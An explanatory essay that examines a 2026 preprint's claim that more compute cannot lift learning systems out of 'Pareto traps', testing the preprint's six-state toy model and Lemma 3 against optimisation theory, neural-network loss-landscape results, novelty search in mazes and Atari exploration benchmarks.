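# Whether more compute or stronger optimisation can overcome stagnation in learning systems

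## The claim about fixed regimes and where it comes from

A learning system is a program that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data or feedback, such as a chess program that learns by playing against itself or the language model behind a chatbot. A system may keep getting faster or more accurate at tasks it already handles without becoming able to do any new kind of task. This is called developmental stagnation. Developers can respond by scaling up the same method, with a larger model, longer training or more data, or by changing the method. Scaling up is simpler because it takes money and hardware but no new idea. Researchers disagree about whether it can overcome stagnation.

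In a February 2026 preprint, Truong Xuan Khanh and Truong Quynh Hoa of the Hanoi company Clevix trace stagnation to the rule by which a system accepts or rejects changes in its behaviour. As long as that rule stays the same, they argue, more scale or training is unlikely to bring new abilities.

### Some basic terms

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes such a network as passing data through layers of connected nodes, with training adjusting the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths are the network's weights, or parameters. Training needs an objective, the quantity that the adjustments should raise or lower, such as the points a program earns in a game. It also needs an update rule, which turns each result into a small change to the weights. The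 usual rule changes the weights in whichever direction improves the objective fastest from their current values. It takes no account of more distant settings, so in principle a network can get stuck where every small change worsens the objective, even though a much better setting exists elsewhere.

Compute is short for computational resources: the chips that do the calculations, with the software and infrastructure around them. Scale is the amount of compute, model size, training time, data or search that developers use while keeping the method unchanged. Optimisation pressure is how long and how hard they push a system towards a given objective. Researchers have observed regular relationships between scale and performance, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls scaling laws. A curve of performance against scale may flatten for a stretch, called a plateau, and then climb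 again. Or it may approach a ceiling, or asymptote, that no amount of compute would carry it past. Someone who stops scaling up on the flat part of the curve cannot easily tell whether it was a plateau or a ceiling.

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Later stages adapt the base model. One of them is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for results without giving it worked examples to copy. For example, the model attempts a maths problem, a checker marks the answer, and the update rule makes successful attempts more likely. Reward can only strengthen what the system has tried, so the system needs exploration, which means trying actions whose value is still unknown. A system that explores too little can perfect a mediocre strategy and never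 find a better one.

### Trajectories, dominance and traps

Khanh and Hoa extend this worry from single settings of the weights to whole courses of development. They treat intelligence as a property of a trajectory, the full sequence of situations a system passes through and actions it takes, where most evaluations look at a score at one moment. In their formal setting a trajectory τ starts in a state x₀ and runs for T steps. Each step adds to several costs at once, and the total of cost i along the trajectory is

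Jᵢ(τ) = Σₜ ℓᵢ(xₜ, aₜ, t),

where xₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action the system takes there, and ℓᵢ the amount of cost i that the step adds. The costs might be effort spent and opportunities missed. One trajectory dominates another if none of its totals is higher and at least one is lower. A trajectory that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and many can be so side by side, one cheap in effort and another rich in opportunity.

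Suppose a two-finger typist's work for a year takes 100 hours at the keyboard and produces 500 errors. If the typist learned to touch-type that year, the work would take 80 hours and produce 400 errors, including the slow first month. Learning is better on both measures, but the typist cannot get there through a series of small improvements. Practising the new technique for one day makes that day slower and leaves the rest of the year unchanged, so a typist who judges one day's change at a time will always reject it. The two-finger technique still improves a little in the meantime.

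Khanh and Hoa's name for this predicament is a Pareto trap. Their definition sets two conditions. No trajectory in the trap has a dominating alternative in its neighbourhood, which consists of all trajectories that differ from it in at most ε actions, ε being a small whole number. And a dominating trajectory does exist outside the trap, but the way to it leads through a temporary worsening. The dominance regime is the rule by which the system accepts or rejects changes, in this case "refuse anything that makes matters worse for now". The best score available inside the trap is the system's "dynamic intelligence ceiling",

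C = sup f(J(τ)), with τ ranging over the trap,

where f turns the several costs into a single number and sup means the least upper bound. Training inside the trap can bring a system up to C without raising C. This ceiling differs from the asymptote of a performance curve, which concerns what happens as compute grows. Compute does not appear in the formula for C at all, so the conclusion that scale cannot raise C holds only if scale leaves the trap itself as it was.

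That condition matters because whether a set of trajectories is a trap depends on ε. If the typist could consider changing 60 days at once, the benefit of touch-typing might show up, and the typist would then adopt it under the same rule of accepting only improvements. If ε equals T, the system can compare its trajectory with every other, so there are no traps, because any dominating trajectory outside the set would lie within the neighbourhood. Comparing more alternatives takes more compute, so a system with more compute may escape a trap without any change to its standard of dominance.

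Khanh and Hoa come close to granting this. They list three circumstances in which traps do not arise: the system judges dominance over full trajectories, without local constraints; exploration can jump anywhere without incurring a penalty on the way; or the space of trajectories is convex, meaning roughly that no barrier separates the worse from the better. They conclude that traps are structural but not universal.

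Some traps are harder to leave than others. Khanh and Hoa divide traps into four types and propose a measure of the difficulty, the Trap Escape Difficulty Index:

TEDI = αD + βS + γB.

D is the escape distance, how far the system must move to get out. S represents structural constraints, which close off possible routes. B is behavioural inertia, the system's tendency to keep acting as it already does. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts towards the total. The index is meant to separate ceilings that a modest restructuring could lift from those that need a different rule of dominance.

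### How far the claim reaches

Khanh and Hoa's central claim is that when the index is high, "further optimization within the same dominance regime is unlikely to yield qualitative gains", whatever the scale or length of training. A qualitative gain is success on a kind of task that the system failed before, as opposed to a higher score on tasks it could already do. Scores could therefore rise for years without contradicting the claim, but Khanh and Hoa predict that the gains will be on kinds of task the system can already do.

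Their claim is stronger in the abstract than in the discussion of scope. In the abstract, they call ceilings "inevitable geometric consequences" of dominance, independent of learning progress or architectural scale. In the discussion of scope, they allow that not all stagnation comes from Pareto traps, and that a ceiling in practice does not by itself prove that a system is in one. They also expect systems with low TEDI to escape through modest restructuring. The careful version is more defensible, and also much harder to disprove, because "unlikely" allows exceptions even where TEDI is high.

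The greater difficulty is that nobody can yet say where TEDI is high. Khanh and Hoa offer no settled procedure for estimating it in large or continuous systems, which include every modern neural network, and they let the choice of approximation depend on the domain. Without a measurement, no one can tell in advance whether a stagnating network is in a deep trap. The depth could only be inferred afterwards, from whether scale had helped, so the index could not be used to predict whether it would. This question also arises in Khanh and Hoa's own work. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that suddenly generalise long after they have memorised their training data, which looks very like a qualitative gain from more of the same training.

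### What evidence Khanh and Hoa offer

The preprint contains no data from trained systems. It describes itself as minimal and structural, and supports its argument with short proofs and a simulation of an agent that moves among six states. It also suggests that traps could explain the loss of diversity that *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) attributes to runaway feedback, but this reinterprets other results without adding a new test.

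The measurements come from a companion paper, *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (Truong and Truong, 2026), which introduces a benchmark called Workshop World. A system must craft a target object from raw materials by following recipes, within a budget of actions. Four settings control the difficulty: the minimum number of steps needed for a solution, the number of constraints on the finished object, the number of distinct modules it needs, and the share of the rules that stay hidden until the system tests them. The generator also plants deceptive local optima, which are recipes that look promising but lead nowhere. The benchmark is well designed for finding traps, since it rewards planning and punishes greedy accumulation.

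The benchmark comes with two measures. The Progressive Difficulty Ceiling is the highest difficulty at which a system still solves more than a set share of the problems, 70% by default. The Ceiling Drift Rate is the change in that ceiling between the first and last phases of evaluation, divided by the time between them. If a system's ceiling rose from level 4 to level 6 over two phases, the drift rate would be one level per phase. A separate novelty score compares the modules and order of steps in each successful solution with those in earlier ones, to distinguish a system that finds new kinds of solution from one that repeats the same kind more efficiently. However, difficulty has four components, and the definitions don't specify how to rank a problem with more steps against one with more constraints, so the "highest" difficulty is undefined.

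Truong and Truong report that in early phases success falls off sharply beyond a certain difficulty, and further optimisation mostly improves efficiency below that point. In later phases the frontier moves outwards in jumps, and the solutions stay varied. They present these results as curves and descriptions but name no tested system, so it is hard to know what produced the curves. They state that comparing specific systems was not their aim, and they leave applying the measures to concrete agents, such as language-based ones, to ongoing and future work.

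Even at face value, the results would not settle whether scale can lift a ceiling. Every system had the same resource budget, so compute never varied independently. The phases could correspond to different stages of training, so a ceiling that moves outwards in later phases might reflect longer training, restructuring or both. Truong and Truong infer restructuring because the ceiling moved in jumps. The two papers also define the ceiling differently. In the companion paper it is the highest competence a system can attain with its current resources, explicitly including compute, so more compute may well raise it. In the preprint the ceiling is independent of scale.

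### The essay they cite, and what it argues

Khanh and Hoa appeal to outside evidence at one point, for their claim that increasing scale or optimisation pressure often brings diminishing returns in adaptability. They cite a 2017 book by José Hernández-Orallo on the evaluation of intelligence and *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues nearly the opposite, concluding from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the steadily falling price of computation. Researchers plan as though the supply were constant, but massively more soon becomes available.

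The essay bases its argument on historical cases. The methods that defeated the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in computer Go some 20 years later, combined with self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later continued the trend. Computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed notions of edges and shapes.

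Sutton does describe a plateau, which may be why he is cited, but it occurs in systems into which researchers have built their own knowledge. In his account, such knowledge helps in the short term and then holds progress back, until an approach based on scaling search and learning overtakes it. A defender of Khanh and Hoa could fairly answer that each of these breakthroughs also replaced one method with another, so a change of regime came first and scale helped only afterwards. Khanh and Hoa would still disagree with Sutton, because he holds that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily" once researchers have adopted them, and they expect a learning system to stall within its regime.

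Sutton has since expressed doubts about scaling large language models. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether these models are a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they are clearly a way of using massive computation, and will scale "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform much better and eventually to supersede them. Like Khanh and Hoa, Sutton thinks that more of the same will not be enough in this case, but his worry is about where the data come from. A system that ran short of human text could improve with a new source of experience without first having to get worse.

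### Terms for a fair test

Ordinary neural-network training does not compare whole trajectories or check a list of costs for dominance, so the idea of a dominance regime needs translating before anyone can test it. The nearest equivalent is the combination of objective, update rule and source of training experience, which together determine which changes to the network survive. For any case of stagnation, we can then ask what the researchers scaled, what they held fixed, whether a new ability appeared or only scores on old tasks rose, and what, if anything, ended the plateau.

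The answers depend on sorting each intervention into the right class before looking at the result.

| Class | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The amount of compute, model size, training time, data or search | A deeper network; ten times as many games of self-play; a wider search under the same rule |
| Regime change | The objective, the update rule or the source of training experience | A bonus for novelty; a switch from human games to self-play |
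| Engineering repair | Neither of these | Higher numerical precision; the correction of a software fault |

A system that learns from its own actions sees different data as it improves, but the regime has not changed because the data come from the same source. If a larger model starts to explore more widely under the same objective and update rule, the wider exploration is an effect of scale. When researchers change scale and regime together, as is common in current practice, they cannot attribute an improvement to either one without a further experiment that separates their effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in initial training, while recent gains have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra compute at the time of use.

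The classes need to be fixed in advance because of how Khanh and Hoa treat existing remedies. They hold that exploration bonuses and randomness may fail to end stagnation unless they relax the dominance rule, and that methods which do address stagnation, such as novelty search or a curriculum of graded tasks, can be understood as implicitly modifying that rule. Together, these statements fit any outcome, because a remedy that fails is taken to have left the regime alone and one that succeeds is taken to have changed it implicitly. If every success of scale could be called a hidden regime change in the same way, no experiment could count against the claim.

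With the classes fixed, a new ability that appears when researchers increase scale alone is a counterexample to at least the strong version of the claim. If an engineering repair ends a plateau, the regime was not the obstacle. A finding that scale did not help is weaker evidence for the claim, because a plateau that outlasts a tenfold increase in compute might still end with a hundredfold one. The best support for Khanh and Hoa would be an experiment in which a large increase in scale achieved nothing and a change of regime, using the same compute or less, then ended the plateau.

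## The argument tested on the paper's own toy model

Khanh and Hoa print the code of their six-state simulation, the preprint's only worked example, in an appendix. They take the result as confirmation that ceilings come from the dominance rule, independently of scale. But the model is small enough to check by hand, and the agent they describe as trapped is not in a Pareto trap by their own definition. It can improve under the same costs if it uses more compute to look ahead.

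### Six states and three actions

The states run from 0 to 5 and stand for levels of complexity. The agent starts at state 0 and takes 30 steps. At each step it chooses one of three actions. Exploit leaves it where it is, Explore moves it up one state, and Restructure moves it to a random state no lower than its current one.

Every action adds to two costs, and the agent wants both to be low. J₁ is the immediate cost, such as effort, and J₂ is the opportunity cost of not being at a higher level. At state s, Exploit adds 0.1 + 0.05s to J₁ and 1/(s+1) to J₂. Explore adds 0.8 to J₁ and 0.5 + 0.3(5−s) to J₂. Restructure adds 2.0 and 1.0 + 0.4(5−s). The sum of the two costs for a single step is therefore:

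| State | Exploit | Explore | Restructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.80 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 2.50 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2.20 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 3.00 |

The simulation compares three agents. One acts at random. The "point-wise" agent picks the action with the lowest summed cost for the current step. In the table, that action is always exploit, so this agent stays at state 0 for all 30 steps. The "trajectory-dominant" agent climbs to the higher states, and Khanh and Hoa credit it with escaping the trap.

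### The trapped agent is not in a trap

Thirty Exploits at state 0 give J₁ = 30 × 0.1 = 3.0 and J₂ = 30 × 1 = 30. Every other sequence of actions has a higher J₁, because 0.1 is the smallest immediate cost in the model and only Exploit at state 0 has it. Always exploiting is therefore Pareto-optimal, despite a great deal of missed opportunity, and there is no Pareto trap because no alternative dominates it.

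Khanh and Hoa's proof that the agent is trapped goes wrong here. They reason that any deviation is dominated because it raises J₁, but a deviation that also lowers J₂ is not dominated by the original trajectory. If the agent replaces its first Exploit with an Explore and then exploits at state 1, J₁ rises from 3.0 to 5.15 and J₂ falls from 30 to 16.5, so neither trajectory dominates the other.

The preprint therefore needs to state its acceptance rule more exactly. Khanh and Hoa describe trajectory-dominant optimisation as avoiding dominated trajectories. A system that rejects only dominated changes could accept the trade just described and leave state 0. The agent would be confined there only under a stricter rule, which accepts a change only if it dominates the agent's present behaviour. Even then, the agent is refusing a trade-off, and no outright improvement is available.

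### Looking further ahead

The point-wise agent doesn't use dominance. It adds the two costs together, and it does poorly by that measure. Its 30 steps cost 33 in total, and changing only the first action cuts that to 21.65. Always exploiting is therefore not a local optimum for the summed cost, even in the smallest possible neighbourhood, where only one action changes. The agent misses the improvement because it compares costs for the current step and ignores later steps.

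Suppose the agent still minimises summed cost but plans several steps ahead and replans at every step. Over four steps, staying at state 0 costs 4.4 and moving up once costs 2.8 + 3 × 0.65 = 4.75, so it stays. Over five steps, staying costs 5.5 and moving up costs 5.4, so it moves. It then moves from state 1 to state 2 only if it plans at least 17 steps ahead. Over 17 steps, moving costs 11.03 and staying costs 11.05.

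| Steps the agent looks ahead | Highest state reached | Total cost over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 33.0 |
| 5 to 16 | 1 | 21.65 |
| 17 to 30 | 2 | 20.23 |

An agent that tried every sequence of actions would have to check 3⁵ = 243 sequences to look five steps ahead and 3¹⁷, about 129 million, to look 17 ahead. Looking 16 steps ahead instead of five multiplies the work by 177,147 and brings no improvement, but looking 17 steps ahead ends the plateau.

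The amount of computation the search needs also depends heavily on the agent's method. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and records the best way to finish from each state. With six states, three actions and 30 steps, it needs 540 evaluations to find the best plan for the whole run. This shortcut relies on the model having few states and known rules, which real learning systems seldom have.

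The best plan is to explore twice and then exploit at state 2 for the remaining 28 steps. A lucky Restructure can bring the cost slightly lower, to 19.5, but plans that start with Restructure cost at least 20.4 on average. Moving on to state 3 would lower the cost only over 52 steps or more. Stopping at state 2 is therefore the right decision under these costs, though it looks like stagnation to anyone who judges the agent by the state it reaches.

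Khanh and Hoa's successful agent does no planning. It follows a hand-written rule. At every step it restructures with a probability of 10%, and otherwise it explores below state 3 and exploits from state 3 up. It keeps restructuring even at state 5, the highest state. Its total cost averages about 29, with J₁ around 15.5 and J₂ around 13.7. The planned route has a J₁ of 7.2 and a J₂ of 13.0, so it dominates the average result of the agent meant to illustrate trajectory dominance.

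A defender could reply that the length of the agent's view is part of its dominance rule, so a longer view is a change of regime. Khanh and Hoa do list judgement over full trajectories among the conditions under which traps disappear. But they also say that their agents differ only in dominance criteria, not in computational resources. In this model a longer view requires only more computation, and the costs and the preference for a lower total stay the same. If a longer view counts as a new regime, then enough compute can produce a new regime, and ceilings depend on scale.

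### Lemma 3, and a trap that works

The failure of one example would matter less if the preprint had a sound general proof that traps exist. Lemma 3 is meant to show that Pareto traps exist whenever the set of achievable cost totals is not convex, meaning that the straight line between some two of its points leaves the set. The proof assumes that the front, which consists of the cost totals of all non-dominated trajectories, splits into separate pieces, and it selects a piece other than the best. Trajectories in that piece are supposed to be "globally dominated by trajectories in superior components". This contradicts the definition of the front, which includes only non-dominated trajectories.

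The lemma is also false as stated. Khanh and Hoa assume a finite number of trajectories, and a finite set of two or more points is never convex, so the lemma would imply a trap in every problem with at least two different cost totals. But there is no trap in a single choice between an option that costs 0 in effort and 1 in opportunity and another that costs 1 in effort and 0 in opportunity, because neither dominates the other.

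Traps can still exist, as a simpler example shows. Two switches are both off, with a loss of 1. Turning on either one raises the loss to 2, and turning on both lowers it to 0. With a single loss to minimise, one setting dominates another whenever its loss is lower. A system that changes one switch at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at a loss of 1 however long it runs. If it also tests changing both switches at once, it will go directly to 0 under the same rule.

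The number of trials needed for this kind of escape grows quickly with the number of switches that must change together. Suppose there are 100 switches, and the loss is 1 when all are off, 0 when exactly five particular switches are on, and 2 for every other setting. A system that tests every change of five switches needs up to 75,287,520 trials, which a computer making a billion trials a second would finish in less than a tenth of a second. If the solution needed ten switches, the system would need up to about 17 trillion trials, which would take nearly five hours. With 20 switches, the search would take up to about 17,000 years. Accepting temporary increases in loss would help little here, because all the other settings have the same loss and there is nothing to indicate which switches matter.

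### What it costs to cross a barrier

Most real problems offer some slope to follow, and mathematicians have studied for decades how long it takes to cross a barrier in such problems. One method, simulated annealing, imitates the slow cooling of a solid. It proposes small random changes and accepts every improvement. It also accepts a change that worsens the objective by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time, so it accepts many harmful changes early on and almost none later.

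Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found how slowly the temperature must fall for simulated annealing to converge on the best solutions. Let d be the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global, which is roughly the climb needed to get out of it. If the temperature at step t is c/log(1+t), the method converges if and only if c is at least d. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain why. Each attempt to escape succeeds with a probability of about exp(−d/T), where T is the temperature. On this schedule, that is about t^(−d/c). The sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite if c is at least d, so the method keeps escaping. If c is smaller, the sum is finite, and the method may escape only a few times and then stay stuck for ever.

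Eventual convergence can still take an impractical amount of time. On Hajek's schedule with c = 10, the temperature needs about 485 million steps to fall to 0.5 and about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ to fall to 0.25. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis caution that the constants in such results are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so the analysis can't show that annealing is better than checking every solution. More recent theory still gives exponential running times. For a continuous form of annealing, *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) gives a running time that is roughly exponential in the barrier height divided by the desired precision.

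*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) directly compares accepting worse solutions with refusing them. It scores solutions so that higher is better, which turns the barrier into a valley between two peaks. One algorithm never accepts a worse solution. It flips each of n bits with probability 1/n, so it usually changes one bit but occasionally changes several, and it has to cross the valley in a single jump. The time this takes grows as n^ℓ, where ℓ is the distance to the first point at least as good as the starting peak. Another, the Metropolis algorithm, is annealing at a constant temperature. It flips one bit at a time and can walk down into the valley and up the other side. This takes time roughly n·exp(αd), where d is the depth of the valley and α is one divided by the temperature.

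The better rule therefore depends on the shape of the valley. The following figures assume n = 10,000 and ignore constant factors. For a valley of depth 5 that takes an eight-bit jump to clear, the algorithm that rejects losses needs about 10³² steps, and Metropolis with α = 1 needs at most about 4 million. For a valley of depth 100 that takes only a three-bit jump, the algorithm that rejects losses needs about 10¹² steps, and Metropolis with α = 1 needs at least 10²⁵. Metropolis can be faster in the second valley too, at about 200,000 steps, but only if someone sets α to about 0.02 to suit that valley. A system that doesn't know the valley's shape can't tune α this way.

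Oliveto and colleagues also studied a chain of valleys in which each peak is higher than the last. If the peaks rise steeply enough for the temperature used, the total crossing time is about the time for one valley multiplied by the number of valleys. A long series of modest valleys is therefore much easier to cross than one deep valley.

These results support Khanh and Hoa in one respect, since a change in the acceptance rule can make an enormous difference. But the algorithm that refuses every loss does cross the valley in the end, without any change of rule, because it sometimes proposes large jumps. It is also uncertain how often the accepting rule wins outside problems designed for it:

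- On one benchmark, *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) proves that a class of algorithms that never accept a worse solution needs at least on the order of n³ steps, and that Metropolis is significantly faster. For n = 100 that is about a million steps, which is slow but feasible.
- In its review of earlier theory, *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) finds no conclusive picture, and cites a case in which accepting losses pays only within a small range and with very careful choice of parameters.
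- In search with several objectives, the setting closest to Khanh and Hoa's, *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) proves an exponential speed-up from adding randomness to the rule for which solutions survive.
- Some problems defeat every rule. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* describes a class of functions on which any method that learns only by testing candidate solutions needs exponentially many tests.

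### Whether larger networks have fewer traps

Neural networks differ from these search problems because enlarging the network changes the problem itself. A larger network has more weights, and each new weight gives training another direction to move in. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that escape may be likely when there are many paths, even if it is very unlikely along any one of them. Whether extra size removes traps in practice depends on the loss landscape, the surface formed by a network's error at every possible setting of its weights. Training can get stuck in the landscape's bad local minima, short of the best setting.

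Li, Ding and Sun (2018) proved in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* that if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, the landscape has no bad basins, which are low regions surrounded by higher ground. From any point, an arbitrarily small nudge leads to a path that runs downhill all the way to the best possible fit. This is because, with so many neurons, the nudge makes the layer's responses to the examples independent of one another, and adjusting the output weights alone is then enough to fit every example. The guarantee fails with one neuron fewer than examples, since Li and colleagues constructed data for which a one-layer network of that width has a bad strict minimum.

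In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) measured how much a little extra width helps by training "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with 17 hidden neurons. Each student had at least as many neurons as the teacher, so a perfect solution always existed. Huang et al. simulated training from 10,000 random starting points for each student size.

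| Outcome of training | 17 neurons | 18 neurons | 19 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect solution | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| Trap with one reversed neuron | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trap with three reversed neurons | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |

In these traps some of the student's neurons point away from the teacher's, and the rest adjust to compensate, so no small change helps. Adding one neuron completely destabilises the simplest traps. More complicated ones survive, but training seldom ends in them once two neurons are added. A separate comparison of training methods in the same paper gives a lower success rate of 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent with 19 neurons, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though both sets of results clearly show one. Huang and colleagues changed only the student's width, and most runs that would have got stuck no longer did. This contradicts any claim that scale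 can never remove a trap, although fitting a known target more closely is less than gaining a new kind of ability.

Widening the student network does not always help. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with three hidden neurons whose landscape has a bad local minimum for students of every width from three upwards. The proof checker Lean has verified the result. It is compatible with the threshold that Li and colleagues found, because Zimmermann and colleagues measured error over unlimited data, and no finite network can have as many neurons as there are data points. They then added a skip connection, a direct linear link from the network's input to its output. For teachers of this type, the link removes every bad minimum in which the student's output weights are non-negative, if the student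 is at least as wide as the teacher.

Khanh and Hoa predict this pattern, in which unlimited scale fails and a change of structure succeeds. However, the skip connection does not change the objective, the update rule or the source of training experience. By the classification set out earlier, it is an engineering repair, and the dominance regime did not have to change. Zimmermann and colleagues also state that their results describe the landscape and do not show that any particular training method will reach the best solution.

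Two further results limit what width can do. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) shows that some networks have bad local minima at any width. Wide networks always have a path out of these minima, but training can still settle in them from a substantial range of starting points. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) considers training with a penalty on large weights, and finds a worst case where the network ends in a bad minimum unless its size is comparable to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of data points. With 100 data points, avoiding the bad minimum through scale would take about 10³⁰ parameters, which is possible in principle but not in practice.

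The remaining question is how long training takes to leave a trap that does exist. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment from a random sample of the data. Because of the sampling noise, some adjustments increase the overall error, so the method doesn't follow the strict rule of rejecting every adjustment that does so. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) derives matching upper and lower bounds on the time the method needs to reach the global minimum. Both bounds depend mainly on the hardest set of obstacles it may have to cross on the way, much as Hajek's schedule depends on the deepest local minimum.

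### When the claim holds

Khanh and Hoa's claim is true by definition for a system that considers only changes up to a fixed size and accepts a change only if it dominates what the system already does. The claim therefore needs no experiment, and it has implications for scale only if scaling up leaves both the size limit and the landscape unchanged.

The claim that more compute cannot overcome stagnation is false where a reasonable amount of compute can extend a system's lookahead or enlarge its network. A planner that looks 17 steps ahead and a student network with two extra neurons both get past obstacles that stop smaller versions, with the same objective and the same preference for lower cost.

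In traps between these cases, more compute would allow an escape, but hardly anyone could obtain enough of it. With 100 switches, changing six at a time instead of five raises the number of trials from 75 million to 1.19 billion, which takes about 16 times the compute. A tenfold increase would bring no visible progress. A different rule may need far less compute in such cases, provided that the landscape has some slope for it to follow.

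## Deceptive mazes and Montezuma's Revenge

In some problems the objective provides a slope that leads away from the solution. Researchers in evolutionary computation, a field that improves programs by repeatedly copying, varying and selecting them, call such problems deceptive. Deceptive problems ought to be the best cases for Khanh and Hoa's view that computing resources and data do not set a system's ceiling, because following a score for longer should not help if it leads into a dead end. The best-known evidence comes from a small simulated maze and from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

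### Rewarding new behaviour in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) simulated a robot that has to drive through a maze to a goal within a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, four more show roughly where the goal lies, and a small neural network turns the readings into steering and speed. The networks are evolved with a method called NEAT, which starts with simple networks, lets the best-scoring ones reproduce with random changes, and gradually adds neurons and connections.

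The usual score is f = b − d, where d is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps scores positive. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends finish close to the goal, while the real route passes through places with much lower scores. A robot in one of these dead ends has to lower its score before it can reach the goal.

Novelty search keeps NEAT and replaces the score:

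1. Let each robot drive, and record where it ends up.
2. Find the k nearest endpoints among those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
3. Score the robot by its average distance from them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest. The maze version uses squared distances, so if k is 2 and the neighbours are 3 and 5 units away, the score is (9 + 25)/2 = 17.
4. Add the endpoint to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
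5. Breed from the highest scorers and repeat, stopping when a robot happens to reach the goal.

This score contains no information about the goal. The first robot to stop in a dead end gets a high score, but once several have stopped there, others that do so get a low one, so selection then favours robots that go elsewhere.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (robot drives) per run. As a control, they also ran NEAT with random selection of networks.

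| How NEAT selected networks | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |

On the medium maze, novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average and search by distance took 56,334. On the hard maze, novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations in the runs that succeeded, and search by distance did no better than random selection.

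Repeatedly restarting the distance-based search would still have solved the hard maze, but with roughly 75 to 80 times the compute of novelty search. Its 37 failed runs used a total of 9.25 million evaluations, so it needed at least 3.1 million per success. Novelty search needed about 41,500, counting its one failure. Longer runs might not have worked as well as restarts, because average performance barely changed after 75,000 evaluations.

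The new rule also used more information than the old one. An endpoint has two coordinates, whereas the distance to the goal is a single number that can be the same for robots in quite different places. When Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search using only that distance to describe behaviour, it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. So rewarding novelty helped somewhat on its own, but most of the improvement depended on describing behaviour in a way that suited the maze.

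Removing two of the outer walls almost eliminated novelty search's advantage. Robots could then wander into the empty space outside, where there is always somewhere new to stop. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and search by distance in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. Abandoning the objective helps only where new behaviours tend to lead somewhere useful.

### A game that rarely rewards the player

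*Montezuma's Revenge* is one of 57 Atari games commonly used to test reinforcement learning. The player explores a series of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding hazards. According to the preprint *Go-Explore* (2019), getting from one reward to the next requires precise sequences of hundreds of actions. There are 18 possible actions, so if just 20 in a row had to be exactly right, random play would need about 10²⁵ attempts to find them. The game doesn't require that much precision, but random play still scores 0, against 4,753 for an average human player. Reinforcement learning therefore has no rewarded actions to strengthen at first. The same problem affects language models on problems they never solve. A classical planning method that searches ahead through possible moves also scores 0, because the game has too many situations to search.

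A game that gives no reward for a long time is flat rather than deceptive, so it does not quite meet Khanh and Hoa's definition of a Pareto trap, which requires a temporary loss. Another Atari game, *Pitfall!*, fits better. Random play scores −229 because hazards deduct points. MuZero, a strong planning agent, scores exactly 0, and the human average is 6,464. An agent can climb from −229 to 0 by learning to avoid penalties, but it has to risk them again to find treasure.

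Some large systems have scored modestly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although DeepMind (2020) wrote that all deep reinforcement learning agents since its first, in 2012, had consistently failed to score in it. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes one of these systems, Ape-X, which was built to take advantage of more computation. In Ape-X, 360 copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a shared memory, and a single learner trains mostly on the most surprising parts. It used 22.8 billion frames per game, or about 12 years of continuous play. That is 114 times as many as Rainbow, the strongest earlier agent in the comparison that was not tuned separately for each game.

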